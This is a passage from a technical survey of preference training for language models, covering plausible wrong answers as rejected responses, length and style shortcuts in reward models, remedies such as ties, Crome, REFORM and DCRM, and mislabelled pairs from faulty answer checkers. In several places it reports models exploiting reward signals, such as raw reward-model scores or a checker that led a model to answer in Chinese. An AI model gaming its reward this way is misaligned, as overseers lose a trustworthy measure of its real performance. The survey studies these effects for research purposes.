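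But this also means that the experiment changed more than plausibility. The plausible solutions came from a separate model with its own training, so they probably differed from the ordinary ones in style as well as in the type of error. The evidence that they were plausible is also partly circular, because the reward model that scored them close to correct solutions had also guided their production. On a separate set of pairs, that reward model picked the correct solution 81% of the time, so a model trained to score highly could also have learned to exploit its errors.

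The ablations are a cleaner comparison because the researchers removed one part of the reward at a time and otherwise produced the solutions the same way. They ran these on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the earlier reinforcement learning, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the main table.

| Source of rejected solutions | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 33.28 | 57.93 |
| Full reward | 34.53 | 61.83 |
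| No reward-model score | 32.32 | 59.42 |
| Reward-model score without rounding | 32.34 | 59.44 |
| No format check | 31.54 | 55.65 |
| Right answers allowed | 26.99 | 49.76 |

Removing the reward-model score lowered mathematics performance by 2.2 points, which is the best evidence in the paper that plausibility matters. But performance fell just as much when the researchers used the score without rounding it. They think the model exploited small differences in the raw scores. If so, a plausibility score helps only when the model can't easily exploit it. They also say that removing the judge's grade was similarly harmful, but give no figures.

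The largest effect came from no longer requiring a wrong answer in the reward, not from how plausible the errors were. Without that requirement, correct solutions could enter the rejected set, and the mathematics average fell more than six points below that of the untrained model. The paper doesn't report how many of the rejected solutions were correct, but a search for more convincing mistakes evidently needs a reliable check that they are mistakes.

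### Moderately bad responses

Even if convincing mistakes are better than careless ones, an experiment in *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) suggests that the best rejected response is not the one closest to being right. The researchers collected ten solutions to each of about 10,800 mathematics problems, most of them by having Qwen2-7B-Instruct continue from some point in a correct solution. ChatGPT scored each solution from −100 to 100, using the correct solution as a guide. They then ran plain DPO on Qwen2-7B-Instruct with correct solutions as the chosen responses and four sets of incorrect ones as the rejected responses. The sets had average scores of 7.4, 56.3, 75.4 and 86.4.

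Rejected solutions with moderate scores gave the best results on two school mathematics benchmarks. Liao and colleagues argue that the worst rejected solutions are too different from the chosen ones to teach much, while the best are too similar to the chosen ones for DPO to distinguish.

The sets overlapped too much to show which degree of wrongness works best. The scores in the lowest set had a standard deviation of 67.7, so it mixed hopeless solutions with nearly perfect ones. An average of 86.4 is also suspiciously high for wrong solutions. Some of them may have been right, in which case that set suffered from label noise as well as similarity. The researchers' own method, which learns from a ranked list of solutions to each problem, beat all four versions of DPO. Mixing different degrees of wrongness may therefore be better than choosing a single one.

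*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* tested plain DPO on image captioning with two kinds of rejected captions. GPT-4 made one kind by changing small details in correct captions, and the model being trained wrote the other. On CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, the model scored 136.8 before DPO, 137.2 after training with the altered captions and 135.5 after training with its own. The paper describes many of the model's own captions as easy negatives, meaning rejected responses that are obviously wrong. But they were the model's most likely outputs, so they can't have been obviously wrong to the model. The procedure also rejected any caption that differed from the reference, so some of the rejected captions were probably good descriptions in different words.

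Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, reports a gain over DPO from penalizing a response that the model is already likely to write. The reference model generates this third response for each preference pair by choosing its most probable token at every step. The penalty applies only while the model in training gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.84 with DPO to 46.35, though a different form of the penalty scored 41.36, slightly below DPO. The gain fits the idea that training should target what a model is likely to write, but Sun didn't check whether the penalized responses were bad, so it doesn't show that the model unlearned mistakes.

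### Hard negatives in earlier research

The idea of learning from near-misses is much older than language models. Hamdan and Yuret recount that Patrick Winston argued for it in 1970, in work on how programs can learn concepts from examples. Developers of systems that find objects in images later adopted hard negative mining, which concentrates training on wrong examples that the system nearly accepts.

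In the linear reward model, training on plausible mistakes can raise the weight on correctness more than training on obvious ones. Suppose the model uses four features: on topic, well formatted, fluent and correct. The chosen response has all four. An obviously wrong response has none of them, so one step of size 1 raises each weight to 0.5 and the margin to 2. At that margin, the pair has little further effect, although correctness accounts for only a quarter of the score difference. A near-miss lacks only correctness, so the weight on correctness has to rise to 2, four times as high, to reach the same margin.

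Contrastive learning turned this idea into a formula. In this kind of training, a network learns to place two versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, close together in a space of representations and to place different items, the negatives, far apart. In 2020, Robinson and colleagues proposed in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* that a negative should count more the closer the network currently places it to the item in question. Its weight is proportional to

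e^(κ · similarity)

where κ sets how strongly training favours close negatives. With κ at 0, all count equally. With κ at 5, three negatives with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get about 87%, 12% and 2% of the weight. The weights change during training, because a negative that the network has learned to push away no longer counts as hard.

The closest negatives are also the most likely to be mislabelled. Two photographs that the network represents similarly may both show dogs, in which case pushing them apart teaches the network something false. Robinson and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the weight falls on items of the same kind and subtracted it. Nearly correct solutions cause the same problem in preference data, as the ablation with right answers showed.

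DPO already contains a similar weighting in σ(−m), which reduces the influence of pairs with a large margin. But it reduces the push on both responses together. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* adds a weight on the rejected response alone:

w = σ( average log-probability per token + 3 )

A rejected caption whose average log-probability is −1 gets a weight of 0.88, and one at −6 gets 0.05. The full method, which also changed the training before DPO and left out extremely improbable rejected captions, scored 142.6 on CIDEr. It scored 137.4 with those captions put back and 141.5 with a constant weight instead of the formula, so leaving out the extreme cases mattered more than weighting the rest precisely. All three scores are averages over five runs.

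One reason for such weights is the squeezing effect, which is strongest when the rejected response is improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO itself makes rejected responses improbable during training. A near-miss can therefore become an easy negative before training ends.

### Similar pairs that help and similar pairs that harm

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on "No" and "Never", where the similarity of the two responses caused likelihood displacement. The results here suggest that a wrong response is most instructive when it closely resembles the right one, whereas those experiments suggest that this is when it is most dangerous.

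Distinguishing plausibility from similarity resolves some of the conflict. Plausibility is a property of one response and similarity is a relation between two, so two solutions can both score highly with a reward model but take entirely different routes. Di and colleagues showed that their wrong solutions had about the same range of scores as correct ones, but they didn't measure how similar the responses in each pair were or report whether the chosen responses lost probability. Their results are therefore compatible with CHES, which predicts displacement from the similarity of the model's hidden vectors.

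This distinction can't explain the results of *DiARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026), because the two responses in many of its pairs were nearly identical. The paper uses ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The chosen response was the correct grid, written as text, and the rejected one was an altered version of it. Some alterations shifted the whole picture, others thinned or thickened the shapes, and one changed about 5% of the cells at random.

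DPO on such pairs raised the average score across three models and up to six benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.0 points, depending on the type of alteration. Much of this gain came from one benchmark that appears from its scores to have only 46 puzzles. The researchers also made rejected grids by reversing part of the rule that generates the answer, which produces more meaningful near-misses. Training on these raised the Llama model's score on the original ARC-AGI puzzles by 0.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the group of alterations that includes the random changes. The study had no control with obviously wrong grids, so it shows that near-copies can be harmless but not that they teach more than obvious errors do.

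One explanation is that near-misses mainly help a model rank answers. The full system in *DiARC* searches for many candidate grids and then uses the model's probabilities to select one. Yang, Li and Wang attribute slightly more than half of the newly solved puzzles to better selection and the rest to better candidates. When the models answered the original puzzles directly, without search or other aids, DPO raised two of the three scores by 0.25 points, or one puzzle in 400, and left the third unchanged. Hamdan and Yuret's gains were also in selection. For ranking, it doesn't matter if the right answer loses probability, as long as the wrong one loses more. The same is true of a reward model, whose scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. A model that has to write the answer itself is more vulnerable to displacement.

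This explanation is incomplete, since Di's team tested models that wrote their own solutions and still found small gains. Similarity may also be safe when the responses differ at the decisive step. "No" and "Never" differ in almost nothing that matters, so their difference gives training a poor direction, whereas a sound solution differs from a near-miss by the mistake itself. The successful training on solutions cut off at a critical step fits this explanation. But the theory behind CHES makes no exception for differences that matter. At the first point where two solutions differ, the hidden vector is the same in both, and "42" could still lose probability along with "32" if the model's output vectors for the two numbers are similar.

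The model may also represent similar-looking texts differently, just as it can have similar representations for refusals with different wording. A wrong theorem might change few words in a solution but alter how the model represents everything after it. None of the experiments on plausible mistakes measured this, so it remains a conjecture.

Length alone doesn't resolve the conflict. CHES adds up hidden vectors over the whole response, so a long solution doesn't necessarily dilute the effect. In the extreme case where every hidden vector is the same unit vector, the score is the number of tokens in the chosen response times the number of extra tokens in the rejected one. That gives 10 when the chosen response has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 11, and 25,000 when they have 500 and 550. Long pairs can therefore score much higher than short ones unless one corrects for length.

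The model's certainty about the shared text may matter more. In the earlier example with tweets, the word "sentiment" got an upward push of 0.1 and a downward push of 0.2. If the model had given the word a probability of 0.99 in the chosen response and 0.98 in the rejected one, the pushes would have been 0.01 and 0.02, and the net downward push would have been a tenth as large. The models in *DiARC* had already learned by imitation to write correct grids, so they may have been nearly certain of most unchanged cells. This would explain why such similar pairs did no visible damage.

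An experiment could separate these explanations by pairing the same correct solutions with four sets of rejected ones, which would be either plausible or obviously wrong and have either high or low CHES scores. Researchers would measure how often the trained model ranks a correct solution first, how often it writes one, and whether training lowers the probability of the chosen solutions. If near-misses help mainly with ranking, the plausible set with high CHES scores should improve the model's ranking much more than its ability to write correct solutions.

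## Reward models that learn length and style instead of correctness

A wrong response usually differs from a right one in more than its mistake. It may also be longer, use fewer headings, sound less certain or come from a different model. A reward model can then rank the pair by one of these differences instead of by correctness. It will also rank similar pairs well, so the problem goes unnoticed until the model has to score a correct answer written in the style typical of wrong ones.

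### How length gets ahead of correctness

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one incorrect response of different lengths. The judge picks the longer response in 90 pairs and the correct one in 80, and the two tendencies are independent. We train a linear reward model on two features, length and correctness, and code the difference in each feature as +1 or −1.

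Each pair raises or lowers the weight on correctness by σ(−m), the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response being better. The table sums these changes at two points in training. At the start, σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair. Later, when the model has fitted length but not yet correctness, σ(−m) is 0.1 for pairs whose chosen response is longer and 0.9 for the others.

| Chosen response | Pairs | Push towards correctness at the start | Push once the model has fitted length |
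|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and correct | 72 | +36 | +7.2 |
| Longer and wrong | 18 | −9 | −1.8 |
| Shorter and correct | 8 | +4 | +7.2 |
| Shorter and wrong | 2 | −1 | −1.8 |
| All | 100 | +30 | +10.8 |

The push towards correctness has fallen by almost two thirds, although the model has learned nothing about correctness yet. The 72 pairs that contributed most now contribute little, because length alone already ranks them in the right order. A real network probably also learns length first, since counting words is easier than checking an argument.

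Training until the loss is as low as possible gives weights of 2.20 for length and 1.39 for correctness (the natural logarithms of 9 and 4). The next table compares this model with a scorer that uses only length and one that uses only correctness.

| Test | Length only | Correctness only | Both, fitted to the 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge's 100 labels | 90% | 80% | 90% |
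| New pairs, correct answer longer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New pairs, equal length | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| New pairs, correct answer shorter | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fitted model scores a longer wrong answer 0.81 points above a shorter correct one. More pairs from the same judge wouldn't change this, because the judge picked the longer wrong answer in 18 of the 26 pairs that offered this choice. If the judge always picked the correct answer, the model would eventually get these pairs right. But developers often train for only one or two passes over the data, and training could stop while length still dominated the score.

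### Why equal average lengths may not be enough

One remedy is to balance the data so that chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average. This made the length terms cancel in the first worked example, but that example covered only a single step from zero weights. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calculates where the weights of a linear model settle later in DPO training, while margins are small. It shows that an irrelevant feature can gain weight if it differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if its difference varies with the difference in quality.

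Second, a model can learn to penalize length even when length is balanced in the data. For example, the chosen response might be one point better and 100 words shorter in half of the pairs, and three points better and 100 words longer in the other half, so the average difference in length is zero. For small margins, the loss is approximately log 2 − m/2 + m²/8, which is lowest at a margin of 2. With β at 1, a weight of 1 per point of quality and −1 per hundred words gives every pair a margin of exactly 2 (1 + 1 and 3 − 1), so these weights minimize the approximate loss.

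The two effects can also cancel. If the judge's choices depended only on quality and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting model would put no weight on length, no matter how strongly length and quality were correlated. The theorem therefore describes what usually happens with imperfect judges, and shortcuts aren't inevitable.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and three other attributes were irrelevant but correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of test pairs when the correlation was the same as in training, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it. Their linear experiments confirmed that adding more training data of the same kind does not remove this kind of drop.

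*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared data with weak (10%) and strong (90%) spurious correlations on real tasks and found that the stronger ones often, but not always, harmed models. DPO was relatively robust in mathematics.

### Ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in irrelevant features, and to pick the chosen response at random. Averaged over both labels, the loss on a tie is

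L = −½ · [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. Its gradient is ½ · tanh(m/2) times the gradient of the margin. The two responses have the same quality, so in a linear model this changes only the weights on irrelevant features. If we add 100 ties that differ in length to the 100 pairs from the judge, the weight on length falls from 2.20 to about 0.68, while the weight on correctness only falls from 1.39 to 1.17. The shorter correct answer now scores higher than the longer wrong one. About 40 ties are enough to reverse the order.

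In the hotel test, ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% without the correlation and from 64% to 87% with it reversed, while accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 92%. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect, because tanh(0) is zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore picked the ties with the largest margins in either direction, among other criteria, and needed fewer ties than random selection did for a similar reduction.

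These tests favour ties because the researchers designed the data and knew which attributes were irrelevant. With real responses, somebody has to judge that two answers are equally good. If that judge prefers long answers, the supposed ties will contain the same bias.

### How far current reward models depend on style

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether it persists in five open reward models, four of them near the top of a leading benchmark. A language model wrote a correct answer and a wrong answer to each school mathematics problem in a set, both about 180 words long, and then padded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model that judges correctness should prefer the correct answer equally often with or without the padding.

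None of the five reward models judged correctness independently of length. The oldest, based on a small model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were equally long, but usually preferred the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and padding the correct answer made them more likely to prefer the wrong one. Fein and colleagues point out that the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. The developers appear to have overcorrected, giving short wrong answers an advantage.

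Other shortcuts remain. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they had ranked correctly without the suggestion. Scores also correlated with how typical a text was of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models, which matters when the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources.

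Some of these biases are easy to reduce after training. Fein and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden representations of padded and concise answers, then removed that direction from every representation before the final layer computed the score. When the reward models then picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method failed for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

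### Crome: changing one attribute at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method meant to fix the problem in the training data without first listing the irrelevant features. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example, if an answer correctly names Spain as the winner of Euro 2024, the rewritten copy might name England. The original becomes the chosen response and the copy becomes the rejected one. Both have the same length and format, so only accuracy can explain the label.

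Crome also creates tied pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. For example, if two answers about football are attached to a question about how to boil rice, both are useless, and neither deserves a higher score for being longer or better formatted. Training adds the loss on these ties to the usual loss on the original and rewritten pairs. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or was unsure about.

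They trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known labels. They compared their method with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs made from responses to other prompts. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B with the Bradley-Terry loss. The Chat-Hard category contains trick questions and responses with subtle flaws.

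| Training | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

The team repeated this with two other base models and with a second type of reward model that reads both responses together. Crome had the highest average in all six settings, scoring 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM, with the largest gains in safety and reasoning. On Chat-Hard, which comes closest to testing for attractive wrong answers, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six settings.

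Better evidence of robustness comes from reWordBench, which rewrites prompts and responses without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With one Gemma model, Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting. Yet all the reward models lost accuracy. Relative to RewardBench, Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained.

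The team also used each reward model to pick the best of 32 responses. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 has its own style preferences, so this comparison is weak evidence about style. On a safety test, the responses Crome picked complied with fewer harmful requests and refused about as many harmless ones.

A reward model could satisfy these ties by giving both off-topic answers the same low score, and still favour length when the answers are relevant. Another kind of tie avoids this by keeping both answers with their original question. The language model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one but keeps the worse answer's style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, and the off-topic ones gave the best on RewardBench. Both kinds did better than training on the rewritten pairs without ties, which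 is the clearest evidence that ties help.

Some of Crome's gains might also have come from the rewriting model's own knowledge. Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench when the rewriting was done with the smaller Gemma 3 27B, so it is less likely that the gains came from a strong rewriter alone.

### REFORM: using the reward model to find its own failures

Crome changes the attributes that a language model considers important, but a reward model may have other shortcuts that nobody would guess. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to look for them. A language model trained to write good responses proposes its five most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks the one that gives the lowest reward, with some allowance for fluency. Repeating this for every token should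 produce a good response with a low score. To look for bad responses with high scores, REFORM takes proposals from a model trained on reversed preferences and picks the token that gives the highest reward.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for something to put in a person's shampoo as a prank. The original rejected response suggested dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins, which might cause an allergic reaction, and scored 0.73. REFORM found a long-winded, badly written refusal that scored −3.56. The poor writing partly justified the low score, but a reward model trained for harmlessness should still have scored the refusal higher than the original response.

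Pathmanathan and Huang did this only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. A shortcut could explain why these pairs also have the largest margins. When a new response reversed the order, they paired it with the original response of the other kind and gave the pair the correct label. They then retrained the reward model from scratch. For one data set, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, whereas RRM needed 340,296.

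The retrained models usually lost less accuracy when the good responses were padded or contained repeated or misspelled harmful words, but they were slightly more sensitive to capital letters. On unchanged test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, too few to distinguish either drop from chance. Training the existing reward model further on the new pairs alone left it at 52%, close to guessing.

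Pathmanathan and Huang also had the original and retrained reward models label new pairs for DPO, then compared the scores each model gave to the responses it rejected. The original model gave extremely low scores more often than the retrained model did. Pathmanathan and Huang read the low-scoring responses and concluded that irrelevant features were generally more prominent in them. An extremely low score may therefore be a sign that the model is reacting to a surface feature, though they report no counts and had no independent measure of how bad the responses were.

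Very low scores also affect training. When a rejected response scores far below the chosen one, the pair hardly changes the reward model any more, so the model learns little from the response's other errors.

### Making the two responses more alike

Developers can also reduce irrelevant differences when they build the pairs. In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed having a stronger model revise a response just enough to improve it, then using the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They linked larger differences between the two texts to more distracting signals in training. The approach resembles Crome's rewriting, but it corrects whatever is wrong instead of changing one named attribute, and it requires a stronger model.

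Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, look for suitable pairs among responses that already exist. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, divides a measure of the useful difference between two responses by a measure of their total difference:

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

Here r is the difference between the two responses' scores from a separate reward model, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. Suppose two pairs both have a score difference of 0.04. If the responses in the first pair are 100 edits and 20 units of log-probability apart, its DCRM is 0.01/121, or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵. If those in the second are 500 edits and 200 units apart, its DCRM is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

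Huang and Goyal ran DPO on several data sets with the same 60,000 prompts. The table shows DCRM (in the same units) and length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Source of the two responses | Chosen by | Average DCRM | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 14.2 |
| Both from the model in training | reward model | 7.53 | 22.8 |
| Both from Gemma 2 9B | reward model | 3.15 | 24.6 |
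| Both from Mistral 7B | reward model | 1.68 | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | reward model | 1.17 | 20.0 |
| The same Gemma and Mistral responses | Gemma always wins | 0.44 | 10.3 |

The last two rows are the most informative because only the labels differ. The reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs. Labelling the other 30% in Gemma's favour halved the score and left the trained model worse than it was before training. Some of those labels were presumably wrong, which would do harm by itself. But the change also made the source a perfect predictor of the label, so any trait typical of Gemma's responses could serve as a shortcut. Huang and Goyal found consistent differences in style between the two sources, such as emoji use, and the trained model reproduced them. This may be why labelling by source failed here but worked for Geng's team, whose two models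 came from the same family.

Across more data sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score difference alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. Picking the pair with the highest DCRM from the available responses raised Llama 3.2's score from 22.8 to 24.8 with its own responses and from 19.4 to 21.7 with Mistral's. For Llama 2 7B with its own responses, the gain was only 0.05 points. Dropping the score difference from the formula, which meant picking the most similar pairs, lowered that model's score from 22.4 to 14.8 because it also removed the useful differences.

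DCRM inherits the biases of the reward model used to compute r. If that model scores long answers higher, DCRM counts extra length as a useful difference. DCRM also gives higher scores to similar pairs, which can cause likelihood displacement, though Huang and Goyal found no sign of damage on their chat benchmarks.

A check of what the models learned supports the reasoning behind it. A language model listed the three most prominent differences between the two responses in 200 training pairs from each data set. Only 36% to 43% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as helpfulness. The language model then compared each trained model's answers with its answers before training. After training on Llama 3.2's own responses, 38% of the changes were such improvements, compared with 23% when Gemma's response was always the preferred one. In one data set examined more closely,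 the most common differences in the pairs, relevant or not, were also the most common changes in the trained model.

### Shortcuts in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning has the same problem, which researchers have studied under more controlled conditions. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which colour, shape and texture varied independently. Colour was the easy feature, and even an untrained network represented it well. Networks with a lower training loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. When training concentrated on hard negatives, the networks represented shape and texture better and colour worse.

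They also proved that when all the images being compared share a feature, a network that minimizes the loss ignores that feature. Minimal revisions are designed to use this effect, since length and tone cancel when both responses share them. For the same reason, such pairs can't remove a preference for length that the model already has. Ties can remove it, so they suit a model that is already biased, while minimal revisions are better for preventing a new bias.

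As a remedy, Robinson and colleagues weakened whichever features the network was using at that point in training to tell images apart, so that it had to use others as well. This improved results on colour, shape and texture together. REFORM also looks for what the model currently relies on, but does so by generating text.

### When style is part of quality

All these remedies assume that one can separate irrelevant features from relevant ones. People often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, because it covers more, or a formatted one, because it is easier to use. A table helps someone compare five phones but doesn't belong in a condolence letter. A reward model that ignored length and format altogether would mispredict what many users want.

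A correlation between score and length is not enough to establish a bias. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 on a general benchmark for one newer model, even though they include it among models that were trained against length bias and tend to overcorrect. They use a narrower standard, which is that length alone shouldn't make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. This works for mathematics, where padding a correct answer doesn't make it wrong, but it is harder to apply to advice or creative writing.

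*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test built from human votes. It uses only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the other response was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model can't pass this test by rewarding length, but it could get every pair right by always choosing the shorter response. Some newer models tend to prefer shorter responses, so such a test also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer one.

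Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training. The pattern held over four random seeds. They argue that features such as length and confidence are correlated with each other and partly informative about quality, so when training can no longer exploit one, it exploits the other more.

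A test on a fixed set of responses can miss a new bias, because it may appear only in the responses that the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking those responses for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another.

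## Correct responses marked as rejected

Sometimes the response marked as rejected is better than the chosen one, or just as correct. Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that this is harmful. Mathematics scores fell sharply when Di's team allowed correct answers into the rejected set, and Geng's team found that swapping the labels on Llama's own answers turned a gain into a loss. But Lee's pairs, in which an incorrect answer was chosen over a correct one, did no visible damage. The harm depends largely on whether the wrong labels are random or follow a pattern.

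### How a correct response gets rejected

An annotator can misread an answer, be unable to check it, or click on the wrong one. Judged data usually has no answer key for counting such mistakes, but agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If two annotators err independently with probability e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 75% agreement would imply an error rate of about 15%. This estimate counts differences in taste as errors and misses mistakes that annotators tend to share.

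Labels that prefer the larger model's response are wrong whenever the smaller model does better. Suppose the larger model solves 80% of problems and the smaller one 60%, independently of each other. Exactly one model is right on 44% of problems, and only the smaller model is right on 12%, so 27% of the pairs with one right answer have reversed labels. The real share should be lower, because models tend to fail on the same hard problems.

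Errors by answer checkers are easier to count. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a rule-based checker to grade a reasoning model's answers to a large set of mathematics problems. The checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format, and 38.5% of these were correct according to both language models that reviewed them. A manual check of 200 answers that both models approved found one mistake. The most common causes of wrong rejections were words in the answer or the answer key, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

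Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but miss 14% of correct ones on average, and 22% on a harder data set. A miss rate of 14% can put a much larger share of correct answers among the rejected ones. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the checker misses a share f of correct answers, and it never accepts a wrong one, then the share of rejected answers that are correct is

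p · f / ( p · f + 1 − p )

With f at 14%, this share is 9% if the model solves 40% of problems, 25% if it solves 70%, and 56% if it solves 90%. If f is the same for all problems, rejections are least reliable on problems the model usually solves, unlike accepted solutions, which were least reliable on problems it rarely solved. But f can rise with difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a model-based checker without access to reference answers that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

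When a checker rejects a correct answer, the cause is often trivial. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or a line break. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. With the default settings of Math-Verify, a widely used checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Most of the failures would be easy to fix. The figures aren't error rates for actual training data, because real models don't produce these variants in the same proportions.

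The answer key can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had faulty reference solutions, and that 62% of a sample of database-query problems had annotation errors.

A wrong answer key can reverse the label on a pair. If the correct answer to the shopping problem is 15 dollars but the key lists 25, a solution that ends in 25 becomes the chosen response and one that ends in 15 becomes the rejected one. If the key correctly lists 15 but the checker rejects "15 dollars.", both responses are correct and differ only in form. Correctness then cancels in the linear reward model, so the update depends only on the form of the answer. Such pairs are ties, but unlike the ties Moya's team added, they always have the same form on the chosen side. In one reinforcement learning experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker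 rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

### Random errors

Suppose one response is clearly better, and each label is wrong with probability e. Let m be the margin of the better response over the worse one, and let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the usual loss. Averaged over many such pairs, the loss is

(1 − e) · L(m) + e · L(−m)

This is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − e, which gives the best-fitting margin

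m = ln( (1 − e) / e )

When the fraction of wrong labels, e, is 0.1, the margin levels off at 2.20. With perfect labels it would grow without limit, so wrong labels make the model less confident, but it still ranks the responses correctly as long as e is below one half. At a margin of 2.20, a wrongly labelled pair has a weight of 0.9 in the update and a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.1. There are nine correct labels for each wrong one, so their effects cancel and the margin stops growing.

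Wrong labels also slow training down. At a margin of zero, every pair has the same weight, so each wrong label cancels a right one. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the average gradient shrinks to 1 − 2e of its original size. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) showed that a version of DPO corrected for random flips needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to guarantee the same quality as training on correct labels, at least for a simplified language model.

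| Share of wrong labels | Best-fitting margin | Push at the start, relative to clean labels | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.85 | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 20% | 25 times |

Random errors probably harm DPO mostly by slowing learning and through memorization. A real data set usually has one label per pair, so a model that trains on it long enough can fit the wrong labels individually. The errors' effect on the best-fitting margin seems to matter little, because training never reaches that margin. With β at 0.1, a margin of 2.20 means that the better response has become 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times more probable relative to the worse one.

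### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose that a tenth of the pairs have a property the model can recognize, such as a correct answer that contradicts a popular belief. Annotators mislabel 70% of these pairs and none of the others. The best-fitting margin for pairs with the property is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so the model learns to prefer the wrong answer in those pairs.

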